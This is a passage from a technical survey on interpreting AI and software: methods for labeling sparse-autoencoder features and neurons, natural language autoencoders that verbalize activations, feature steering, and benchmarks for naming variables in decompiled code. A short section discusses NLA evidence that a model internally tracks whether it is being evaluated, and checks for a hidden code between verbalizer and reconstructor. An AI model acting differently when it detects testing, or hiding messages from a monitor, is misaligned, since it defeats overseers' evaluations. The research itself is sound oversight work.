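A prediction can also be useful without matching the original. SymGen named a malware function `get_random_ip`, where the programmer had written `getRandomPublicIP`. Leaving out "Public" matters because the code deliberately avoids reserved addresses, but an analyst looking for the code that picks targets would still know where to start. In another malware sample, GenNm renamed two variables `cmd_ptr` and `matched_cmd`, which made it much easier to see that the loop was looking up commands from a remote server. It also renamed the variable `i` to `tok`,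 but then named the length of part of it `i_len_1`, which refers to the old name.

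## Labeling features from the inputs that activate them

GenNm and SymGen learned from names that programmers had written, but features have no such names. To label a feature, a researcher therefore usually collects passages of text that activate it and looks for what they have in common. Because an SAE has so many features, most researchers now have a language model, called the explainer, read the passages instead.

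The idea began with image networks. Network Dissection (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, compared the image regions that activated a unit with regions that people had marked as lamps, dogs or other concepts, and gave the unit the best-matching label from a fixed list. MILAN (2022) dropped the list and wrote a phrase in ordinary English for each unit. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of neurons in the older model GPT-2, based on passages that activated them. Bricken and colleagues then did the same for SAE features.

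### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this pipeline that labels a million features for about $200. It first runs the model on ten million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and records how strongly each feature activates on each token. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, puts markers around the active tokens and lists their activations. A passage in the prompt looks like this:

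```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
over 5, the 6, moon 9
```

The instructions tell the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, to write one concise description of the pattern and not to list several possible labels. The explainer may leave out uninformative passages. Both rules keep labels short but make it easy to miss a second meaning.

For one feature, the passages included these fragments:

```
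will return to about its
will contractively return
and a return of responsibility
want to quickly circle back
were forced to retreat
```

The explainer's label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often indicate a return, a reversal or some other shift. A person would probably have written "going back". The label gets the grammar partly wrong, because "return" is a noun in the third fragment. Its opening words are also too broad, since they would cover an army advancing.

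The explainer's ability doesn't seem to be the main limit. Paulo and colleagues tested labels by having a second language model use them to predict which passages would activate the feature. It was right about 75% of the time whether the labels came from Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or people, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the explainer 60 passages instead of 40 didn't help either.

The corpus matters more, because a feature that never activates in it can't get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated in the ten million tokens, and another 15% activated at most 200 times. When the team switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. The explainer also gets only short passages, which won't include the cause if a feature depends on something a page earlier.

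### Strong passages, weak passages

The simplest way to choose the 40 passages is to take those with the strongest activations. The alternative is to sample from the whole range, either at random or with equal numbers from each tenth of the activations. Paulo and colleagues give two features for which the choice changed the label completely. The percentages show how often the second model's decisions were correct:

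| Feature | Label from the strongest passages | Label from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| First | A buffer that separates or protects things (74%) | Buffers, zones or cushions; also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (93%) |
| Second | Food, often leftovers, and eating or storing it (89%) | Words near prepositions, articles, and words for possession or quantity (54%) |

For the first feature, the strongest passages gave a label that was too narrow. They were all about buffers, which gave the explainer no evidence that the feature also activates on the television character Buffy. Both labels describe meanings, although "buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy" also share their first four letters. For the second feature, the wider sample hid the pattern, and the explainer gave a description that fits almost any English sentence.

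Over some 500 features, the two methods were nearly equal, with a median of 72% for the strongest passages and 74% for samples from each tenth. Labels from the strongest passages were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but worse at recognizing text that activates it weakly. A researcher who both writes and tests labels on strong activations won't notice that the labels miss weak ones.

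Adding passages that activate the feature weakly doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may not share the pattern. For example, an explainer given mainly the weakest activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature would probably not have mentioned Arabic.

### One neuron, three datasets

A label can also depend on which corpus the passages come from, even if the feature is active in all of them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. In a set of Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

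Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons across four datasets and counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone with only one of the datasets would have found a clear pattern and written a confident label.

They also chose directions at random and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of sets of randomly picked sentences. So a shared pattern among the sentences that most strongly activate a direction is poor evidence that the model uses the direction to represent something.

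Their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space. Going as far as possible in any direction within one region is likely to lead to a small neighborhood of similar sentences. The same direction leads to a different neighborhood in a different dataset.

The result may be less damaging for SAE features. Each sentence had a single activation vector and so had some position along every direction, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most text. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, only 54% of decisions based on labels for an SAE with random, untrained weights were correct. That test used passages from the whole range of activations and passages on which the feature was inactive, so passing it was much harder than finding a pattern in ten sentences. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels written from two different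 corpora scored about equally well. But similar average scores don't show that a given feature got the same label from both, so the safest check is still to look at its activations in several kinds of text.

### Looking for near misses

The pipeline shows the explainer only text that activates the feature, so nothing in the prompt rules out a label that is too broad. Testing the label on random inactive text doesn't help much, because that text is usually about something unrelated. For example, if a feature activates on "return" only in the sense of going back, the label "the word 'return'" is too broad, but a random sample will rarely include the mentions of tax returns that would show this.

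In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) reject candidate labels by finding sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They refine the remaining candidates through a tree of revisions. Their labels have separate components, so one label can describe the several meanings of a polysemantic feature. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) use an agent called SAGE, which proposes several labels for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results.

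Near misses matter most for ambitious labels. A feature that is active while a model works through a problem might be labeled "reasoning" when it actually responds to words like "therefore" that are common in such text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical argument that sparse training can favor such simple cues over the more varied behavior that accompanies them. The paper tests features by inserting selected tokens into text and having a language model construct counterexamples. If inserting "therefore" into a recipe activates the feature as strongly as a proof does, the label "reasoning" is wrong.

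### Labels without passages

Dami Choi and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, trained an explainer specifically for this task by fine-tuning a small Llama model on neuron descriptions that had predicted activations well. The explainer still labels a neuron by reading passages that activate it.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model to write a label from the feature's direction alone. Their verbalizer is a copy of the language model that the SAE describes. It receives the same short prompt every time, and at one layer the system adds the feature's direction to the activations at several positions in that prompt:

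```
h′ = h + 0.2 · n · v/‖v‖
```

Here h is the original activation, v is the feature's direction and n is the average length of the activations at those positions. If n is 50, the system adds a vector of length 10, whatever the length of v. The later layers then turn the altered activations into a label. Training changes only those later layers, because changing the earlier ones would alter the space that gives the directions their meaning.

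Meng and colleagues trained the verbalizer on up to 48,000 pairs of features and labels from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, then compared its labels for new features with Neuronpedia's. A judge model found that the labels from a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of a general sample and 81% of a group of features that the SAE's training had prioritized. Without fine-tuning, Gemma's labels agreed less than 3% of the time.

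The verbalizer generalized beyond the features in one dictionary. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on 64% of a general sample of features from a separately trained SAE for the same layer. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", it produced the label "love of coffee".

Some of the disagreements seem to favor the verbalizer. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the verbalizer labeled it "forever". The verbalizer's label is better because the feature's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever". Another feature's strongest activations were on "lively", in passages about debates and music as well as places. Neuronpedia's label was about energetic social activities and atmospheres. The verbalizer's label, "lively atmosphere", includes the word, but not all the passages describe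 an atmosphere.

Meng and colleagues say their method goes beyond what the activating texts have in common. It does at run time, and it avoids a new corpus run for every SAE. But its training labels came from activating texts, and so did the evidence that "forever" was the better label. They acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia can't show that a label is correct. Unlike GenNm, the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses. The test features had passed a filter for clear patterns and well-supported labels, so the scores don't show how well the method works on the messier features that the filter removed.

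### Describing a whole activation

Even with a perfect label for every feature, someone reading an activation would have to combine dozens of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with English text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer V reads an activation h, from one layer at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce h again:

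```
text:      z = V(h)
rebuilt:   ĥ = R(z)
loss:      ‖h − ĥ‖²
```

R learns by ordinary regression. V learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favors the ones from which R rebuilds h most accurately. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if R does no better than always returning the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. The team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

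The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Before the main training, the researchers therefore trained V and R on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then kept V close to the style of those summaries. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so R seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

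NLAs have helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language.

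NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. They recommend looking for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and checking any conclusion by another method.

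In one such check, the model was writing the second line of a couplet, and the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, and ran R on both versions. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the line most often ended with "mouse" or "house".

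### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. Suppose an NLA describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. R may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector, so a false claim that changed it very little would barely lower the score.

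The part about bad news is a claim about the state's role, so testing it would require an intervention, such as removing the state and checking whether the model becomes blunter.

There was already some evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that a description picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at sorting the same activations into categories.

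One result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against the objection. When they deleted single claims from an NLA's text, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim also hurt more if it was related to the passage. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this order if the score rewards closeness to the activation, because true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

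Changing a word in the couplet's description changed the model's behavior, which might seem a better counterexample. Šekrst and Geld answer that "mouse" leads R to a different region of the activation space, and that the evidence about the state's role came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. Their answer is fair, but the example also shows how NLAs can be useful, because R easily turned an edited sentence into an intervention. Šekrst and Geld propose using the same procedure to check individual claims.

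Both sides therefore agree that an NLA's text is a hypothesis. They disagree more about hypotheses that are hard to check, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA text mentioned testing more often during evaluations than during ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks this difference, but point out that it could represent how artificial the prompts sound rather than a belief about being tested. They also think Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gave the public too strong an impression with its subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

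*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores from two reconstructors, one trained with the verbalizer and one trained independently. The comparison could expose a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor it trained with, but a false claim could still score well with the independent reconstructor if it happens to identify the right activation. The paper therefore judges each claim separately.

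The closest thing to a reply is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which tested NLAs on questions with known answers. (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs.) Some results were encouraging. The small model Qwen3-8B usually guessed an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions revealed information the model couldn't report when asked. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training also made the checkable claims more accurate, but doing so throughout training made the text vague.

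Another of their tests is close to what Šekrst and Geld ask for. The researchers gave the model 31 multiple-choice questions, with a symbol marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last one wrong, they asked it again without the symbol to check whether the symbol had caused the error. A judge model then tried to determine from the NLA's text whether the symbol had caused the error. The judge's accuracy rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving, and none of the changes to the method raised it noticeably. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

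On two other tests, the descriptions got worse with further training while reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether the description mentioned a plausible technique for a math problem the model was solving silently, and the other whether it revealed the period in which a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing think further training may replace such information with details that are more useful for rebuilding the activation.

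## Labeling features from their effect on the model's output

Passages that activate a feature don't show how it affects the model's output, which is why the label for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron left out "John". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war in the output. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but it would be hard to guess either from the other.

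The omission matters most to people who want to steer a model (change its behavior by amplifying or suppressing a feature). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients used to select features with the measured effects of steering them slightly. Depending on the model, the coefficient had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, so relying on it would have steered the model in the wrong direction.

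### Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary

A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities for the next token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' first method, vocabulary projection, puts a feature's direction through this step on its own:

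```
w = U · Norm(d)
```

Here d is the feature's direction, Norm is the model's final normalization, U is the unembedding matrix, and w has one score per token. Suppose a tiny model has four-dimensional activations and Norm(d) is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying it by four rows of U might give:

```
week       ( 2, −1, 1, 0)     2 + 1 + 1 + 0 =  4
month      ( 1,  0, 2, 0)     1 + 0 + 2 + 0 =  3
senator    ( 1,  1, 0, 0)     1 − 1 + 0 + 0 =  0
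never      (−1,  1, 0, 1)    −1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −3
```

This feature pushes the model toward "week" and "month" and away from "never". It has no direct effect on "senator", although "senator" could still activate it.

An explainer model, GPT-4o mini, gets the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The method needs no corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activating passages for every MLP feature in the small model Gemma-2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation as this method, even with a small sample of text.

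### Amplifying the feature

Their second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature's activation held at a high value, and records the logits. For each token in the vocabulary, it averages the change in logit over all 1,024 positions. The explainer then gets the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

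Vocabulary projection treats the feature's direction as if it reached the output unchanged. Amplifying the feature intervenes on the model, so the measured effect includes how later layers respond.

For one feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B, the three kinds of evidence led to these labels, slightly shortened:

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | References to political events and milestones |
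| Vocabulary projection | Measures of time, such as days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Amplification | Time periods, particularly weeks and weekends, along with some programming or markup elements |

If the first label is right, a sentence about an election should activate the feature, and if the second is right, removing the feature should make "week" less likely. Both labels can be right. News reports often mention when a political event took place, so the feature may help the model predict "last week" after a mention of a vote. That explanation is a guess, but someone who amplified this feature to make the model discuss politics would probably get many mentions of weekends.

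Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from passages with labels from vocabulary projection for 100 features, using only labels that had passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described complementary aspects of the feature, and for another 23%, the label from vocabulary projection was a more general version of the label from passages. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

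### Testing labels on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the methods on about 12,000 units, mostly SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, plus neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. They ran two tests on each label.

In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. This test is lenient, but a label still fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature, which is common for SAE features.

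In the output test, the researchers had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified or suppressed the feature. They did the same with two random features and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the feature's label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

These are the pass rates for features from Llama-3.1 8B's MLP layers, with a margin of error of about three points:

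| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Amplification | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three, combined into one label | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| All three, as separate labels joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Labels from passages described inputs much better. Output-based evidence had a smaller advantage on the output test here, and vocabulary projection had none. That advantage was clearer for features in Gemma's residual stream, where labels from passages passed 49% of output tests, compared with 57% for vocabulary projection and 55% for amplification. Even there, output-based labels failed more than 40% of the tests of the effects they were meant to describe.

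Combining the evidence helped. A single label written from all the evidence did best on the input test, and separate labels joined together did best on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed labels help a model write at least one sentence that activates the feature, while concise ones are easier to match to generated text. If so, the scores partly reflect how the labels are written.

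Output-based labels can also help with features that never activate in the available corpus. The researchers took features that Neuronpedia listed as inactive and generated prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so the labels may have contributed little to some of the successes.

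### Describing features from the weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extend vocabulary projection to describe features without a corpus or an explainer. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's embedding matrix, which converts input tokens to vectors, to find tokens likely to activate the feature. They compare the feature's decoder direction with the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes.

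One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes tokens including "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "refrigerated". Another promotes "your" in several languages. Liu and Deng classified a feature as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the Gemma features qualified on the output side, though the share ranged from 10% to 50% depending on how strict the thresholds were.

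The pattern across layers was more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had a clear set of output tokens, but more than half of those in the final layer did. Features with clear input tokens were common in the first few layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Output-based labels would therefore miss that many early features recognize the incoming token.

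To check the projections, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time on real text. Removing one typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.13 or less for a non-semantic feature active at the same position. The paired features had decoder directions of similar length, but each text was the one that activated the semantic feature most strongly, so some of the difference may come from removing a larger activation.

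A feature that promotes no particular token may still have a job in attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes two vectors at each position: a query, roughly what the position is looking for, and a key, roughly what it offers. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature in one layer would affect each head in the next:

```
q = Norm(d) · W_Q
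k = Norm(d) · W_K
score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √n
```

W_Q and W_K are the head's learned query and key matrices, and n is the length of the vectors q and k. A high score means a position with feature i will tend to attend to a position with feature j. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features would direct more than 95% of some head's attention to ten features, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages come from a simulated competition among all the features in the dictionary, whereas only a few hundred might be active in real text. Removing these features on real text changed the predicted head's attention, typically at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature.

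This kind of role is hard to describe in a short label. The label "Makes a head in the next layer attend to feature 812" is informative only to someone who already knows what feature 812 and that head do.

### Redrawing an image with more or less of a feature

In an image model, two features can activate on the same part of the same photographs, one for a color and the other for a texture. Looking at more photographs may not separate them. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead change the strength of one feature and redraw the image. The vision model divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector h. For the patches where the feature is most active, the researchers compute:

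```
h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · d
```

Here z is the feature's activation and d is its direction. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 3 makes the feature three times as strong. The method adds only this difference to the original h, so the SAE's reconstruction errors don't affect the image. A separate decoder network then turns the patches back into an image.

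For one feature, the strongest examples were birds with pale tail feathers. The feature might have been responding to the tail's color, pose or prominence, or to whether the bird was flying. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature, the tail turned white, so color was the best explanation.

They then asked GPT-5.6-Terra which of two similar photographs activated a feature more strongly. On a dataset of North American birds, it was right 63% of the time with a written label, 66% with the images that activated the feature most strongly instead, and 73% when it also had images with low activations. Adding the redrawn images raised this to 75%. The redrawn images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and vision model, but never by more than two percentage points.

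This test may undervalue the method, because it measures only what activates a feature. However, the redrawn image shows how the decoder network responds to the altered patches, which isn't necessarily how the vision model uses them. When Gu and colleagues put the redrawn images back through the vision model, the activation of the feature they had changed moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. The rate was 87% for features that summarize a whole image, which they controlled through combinations of patch features.

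### Features that act through later layers

Vocabulary projection leaves out every layer between the feature and the output. This matters little near the end of the model, but an early feature may work mainly by activating later neurons, which add quite different directions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that vocabulary projection performed worse on the output test in early layers.

Amplifying a feature captures its effects through the later layers, but averaging over many passages can hide those effects. If a feature raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average change is zero, and the explainer won't receive the token.

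Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation by removing individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. They explained the differences using the programming distinction between values and pointers. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as facts about Paris, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase.

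Removing pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects, while removing value-like features more often had organized effects, though usually along several directions. Hoang and colleagues found thousands of value-like features but only 4 to 78 pointer-like ones per task, so the result for pointer-like features is based on a small group.

Labeling a copying feature by the tokens it promotes would be like naming `memcpy` after the data it last copied. An explainer would need to see each prompt alongside the change in output to recognize that the feature is copying.

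### How strongly to amplify

Amplifying a feature slightly can have too small an effect to notice, and amplifying it strongly can break the model. In their output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each feature until the next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount. When they doubled the largest allowed change, amplifying a feature for buying things sometimes produced the word "purchase" over and over. A judge could easily match this text to the label, but it is poor evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

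A feature's effect can also change in kind with the strength of steering, so an explainer could write different labels at different strengths. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The passages that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. A push along the feature's direction, about a third as long as a typical activation, replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher. A push twice as long eliminated all disclaimers.

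Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner switch in Gemma-2-2B. The usual checks for breakdown, which look for loops and abnormal lengths, detected no problems in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal, so a researcher who relied on them could mistake damaged output for evidence of what a feature means. Removing a feature where it is naturally active avoids extreme activations, but the effect may be harder to see.

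### Comparison with type inference

Type inference also uses what happens to a value downstream, such as whether it is passed to `strlen` or used in a signed comparison. In a language model, the unembedding matrix is the closest equivalent to a library function with a published declaration, because each of its rows belongs to a known token. If a direction scores highly against the row for "week", we can tell without further interpretation that it promotes that token.

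A processor's manual defines a signed comparison, and the definition holds in every program and on every run. The neurons and attention heads that read a feature come from training and have no such definition, so researchers have to interpret them too. If someone labels a feature "legal" because it activates a later neuron labeled "court cases", the first label is only as reliable as the second. A similar risk arises when GenNm passes predicted names between functions, but not when a type solver starts from instructions and published declarations.

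Machine instructions can also rule out types. For example, if an instruction reads memory at the address held in a variable, the variable must be a pointer. A network's operations don't rule out interpretations of a feature in this way, because any direction can be multiplied by any matrix of the right size. A feature shown to promote "week" may also suppress other words or affect where an attention head attends. Conflicting uses of a variable can alert a reverse engineer to a cast, a union or a mistake in the analysis, but a feature may really have two unrelated effects.

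The solver's evidence is stronger, but it only supports inferring a type, which leaves many possible names. An output-based label such as "words for weeks and months" is closer to a name than to a type, but a single experiment in a new context could show that it is incomplete.

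## Ground truth from debug symbols and from networks with known mechanisms

Researchers test naming methods on programs they have compiled twice, once with debug information and once stripped. The method predicts names for the stripped copy, and the debug copy provides the correct names. Stripping doesn't change the instructions, so each function starts at the same address in both copies, and researchers can match function names by address.

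### Matching variables byte by byte

Variables are harder to match, because a decompiler divides up memory differently when it has no debug information. Won, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REBench*, give the example of a function that adds up the three fields of a structure called `val`. Counting bytes from the start of the structure, the two decompiled versions compare like this:

| Bytes on the stack | With debug information | Stripped |
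|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | `val.a`, four-byte integer | `local_1c`, four-byte integer |
| 4–5 | `val.b`, two-byte integer | `local_18[0]`, two-byte integer |
| 6–7 | unused | `local_18[1]`, two-byte integer |
| 8–11 | `val.c`, four-byte integer | `local_14`, four-byte integer |

The stripped version has lost the structure and gained an array, because the decompiler treated two bytes of padding as a second element.

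Won and colleagues' benchmark, REBench, matches variables in the debug and stripped copies by their location on the stack. It decompiles the debug copy and, for each function, records a name and type for every stack byte that a variable occupies. It then decompiles the stripped copy, replaces each variable with a placeholder such as `VAR1`, and looks up the placeholder's address to get the original name and type. Recording only starting addresses would miss `local_14`, which starts eight bytes into `val`.

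The published algorithm gives each byte the name of the whole variable, so the correct answer for all three pieces in this example would be `val`. A model that called them `first`, `second` and `third` would be marked wrong, even though those names fit what the function does.

Some earlier researchers took the simpler approach of decompiling the debug copy, hiding the names and asking the model to restore them. This makes the task too easy because the decompiler has already used the debug information to group the three numbers into a structure and give them the right types, which a reverse engineer with a stripped program has to do. If the answers came straight from the debug records, the test would include variables that the model cannot see, because those records list the source's variables and the decompiler often prints more or fewer of them.

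### What the answer key leaves out

Some decompiled variables correspond to no variable in the source code, so no name for them is right or wrong. Examples include the spurious `result` that Dramko and colleagues found and the variables Ghidra prints for stack canaries, which are guard values that a compiler adds so that a program can detect an overwritten stack. Conversely, a source variable that the compiler optimized away leaves no placeholder in the decompiled code, so a naming tool can't be tested on it.

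A map of the stack also omits variables that live only in registers. After filtering, REBench has 3.65 million variables in 64-bit PC code compiled without optimization (`-O0`), but only 1.65 million at the first level of optimization (`-O1`). The number of functions falls much less, from 2.87 million to 2.45 million. Variables moving into registers probably account for much of the difference. The published algorithm also stores one name per byte, so if two variables use the same stack slot at different times, one name would overwrite the other.

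An inlined function has no address, so it has no entry in the answer key. Its instructions count as part of the caller, and the caller's name is the correct answer for both. In the darktable function, the outermost part contributed the least code, so a model that correctly described most of the instructions would be marked wrong.

REBench combines 96 projects, many of which share code, so duplicates are a problem. Won and colleagues removed functions with similar instructions or similar decompiled text, along with very short ones, most of which only call a shared library. This cut the unoptimized 64-bit functions from 4.64 million to 2.87 million. They acknowledge that direct comparison can miss copies that differ in addresses or optimization. Because they trained each model on randomly chosen functions from all four processors and all four optimization levels together, a model might train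 on a function compiled one way and be tested on the same function compiled another way.

### REBench's results

Won and colleagues fine-tuned each of seven open models on REBench's training data and then tested them. The models, which include CodeLlama, Phi-4 and Qwen3, have 13 to 15 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the best F1 score (1 is perfect) among the seven on 64-bit PC code. Near synonyms of the correct name get credit, but types must match exactly.

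| Task | `-O0` | `-O1` | `-O2` | `-O3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names, from decompiled code | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.162 |
| Function names, from machine instructions | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Variable names | 0.207 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Types | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.028 |

Optimization hardly affected how well models predicted function names in decompiled code, but it made variable names much harder to predict. Won and colleagues suggest that inlining and register allocation remove the cues that models rely on. Optimization also leaves a smaller and different set of variables on the stack, so the columns don't cover the same variables. Optimization helped models predict function names from machine instructions, perhaps because it produces shorter and more regular code.

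The best score for function names in decompiled code varied widely by processor, from 0.38 on 32-bit PC code to 0.07 on MIPS. Oddly, 32-bit PC code was much easier than 64-bit. Duplicates that survived the filter may explain this, although they should also have helped with machine instructions, where 32-bit code had no such advantage.

These scores are a poor guide to current frontier models, which are much larger and which Won and colleagues did not test. Several of the seven models also skipped some variables or ran out of room before answering, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to how well they read code. *Assemblage-DeepHistory* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how larger models handle decompiled code, though on a different task. Given a description of a security flaw, a model had to pick the flawed function out of five. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy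 was 88% on source code and 78% on decompiled code, while the smaller Qwen 3.6's fell from 85% to 61%.

### Firmware and malware

Debug information is easy to get for open-source software but hard to get for the programs reverse engineers usually study. REBench leaves out firmware without source code because there would be no ground truth for it.

Won and colleagues separately tested the models on 500 functions from the firmware of small ARM devices. No model scored above 0.09 on function names. One of those names, `HAL_delay`, is common in device firmware but never occurs in the models' training data. On variable names, five of the models scored 0.16 to 0.20 when Ghidra had decompiled the code, about as well as they had on other ARM code. They scored only 0.01 to 0.03 when IDA had decompiled the same functions. The training code had all come from Ghidra, so the models had apparently learned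 patterns in Ghidra's output along with the programmers' habits.

How a program is built also affects its decompiled code. Liu and colleagues collected 73,610 compiled library files, all with debug information, from 248 open-source projects built with three compilers on Linux and Windows. They compared decompiled versions of the same code using a similarity score in which 1 means identical. The score was between 0.53 and 0.69 when only the compiler's settings changed, 0.45 between two compilers on Linux, and 0.29 between Linux and Windows. A benchmark built with one compiler on one system therefore covers only a narrow range of the decompiled code its projects can produce.

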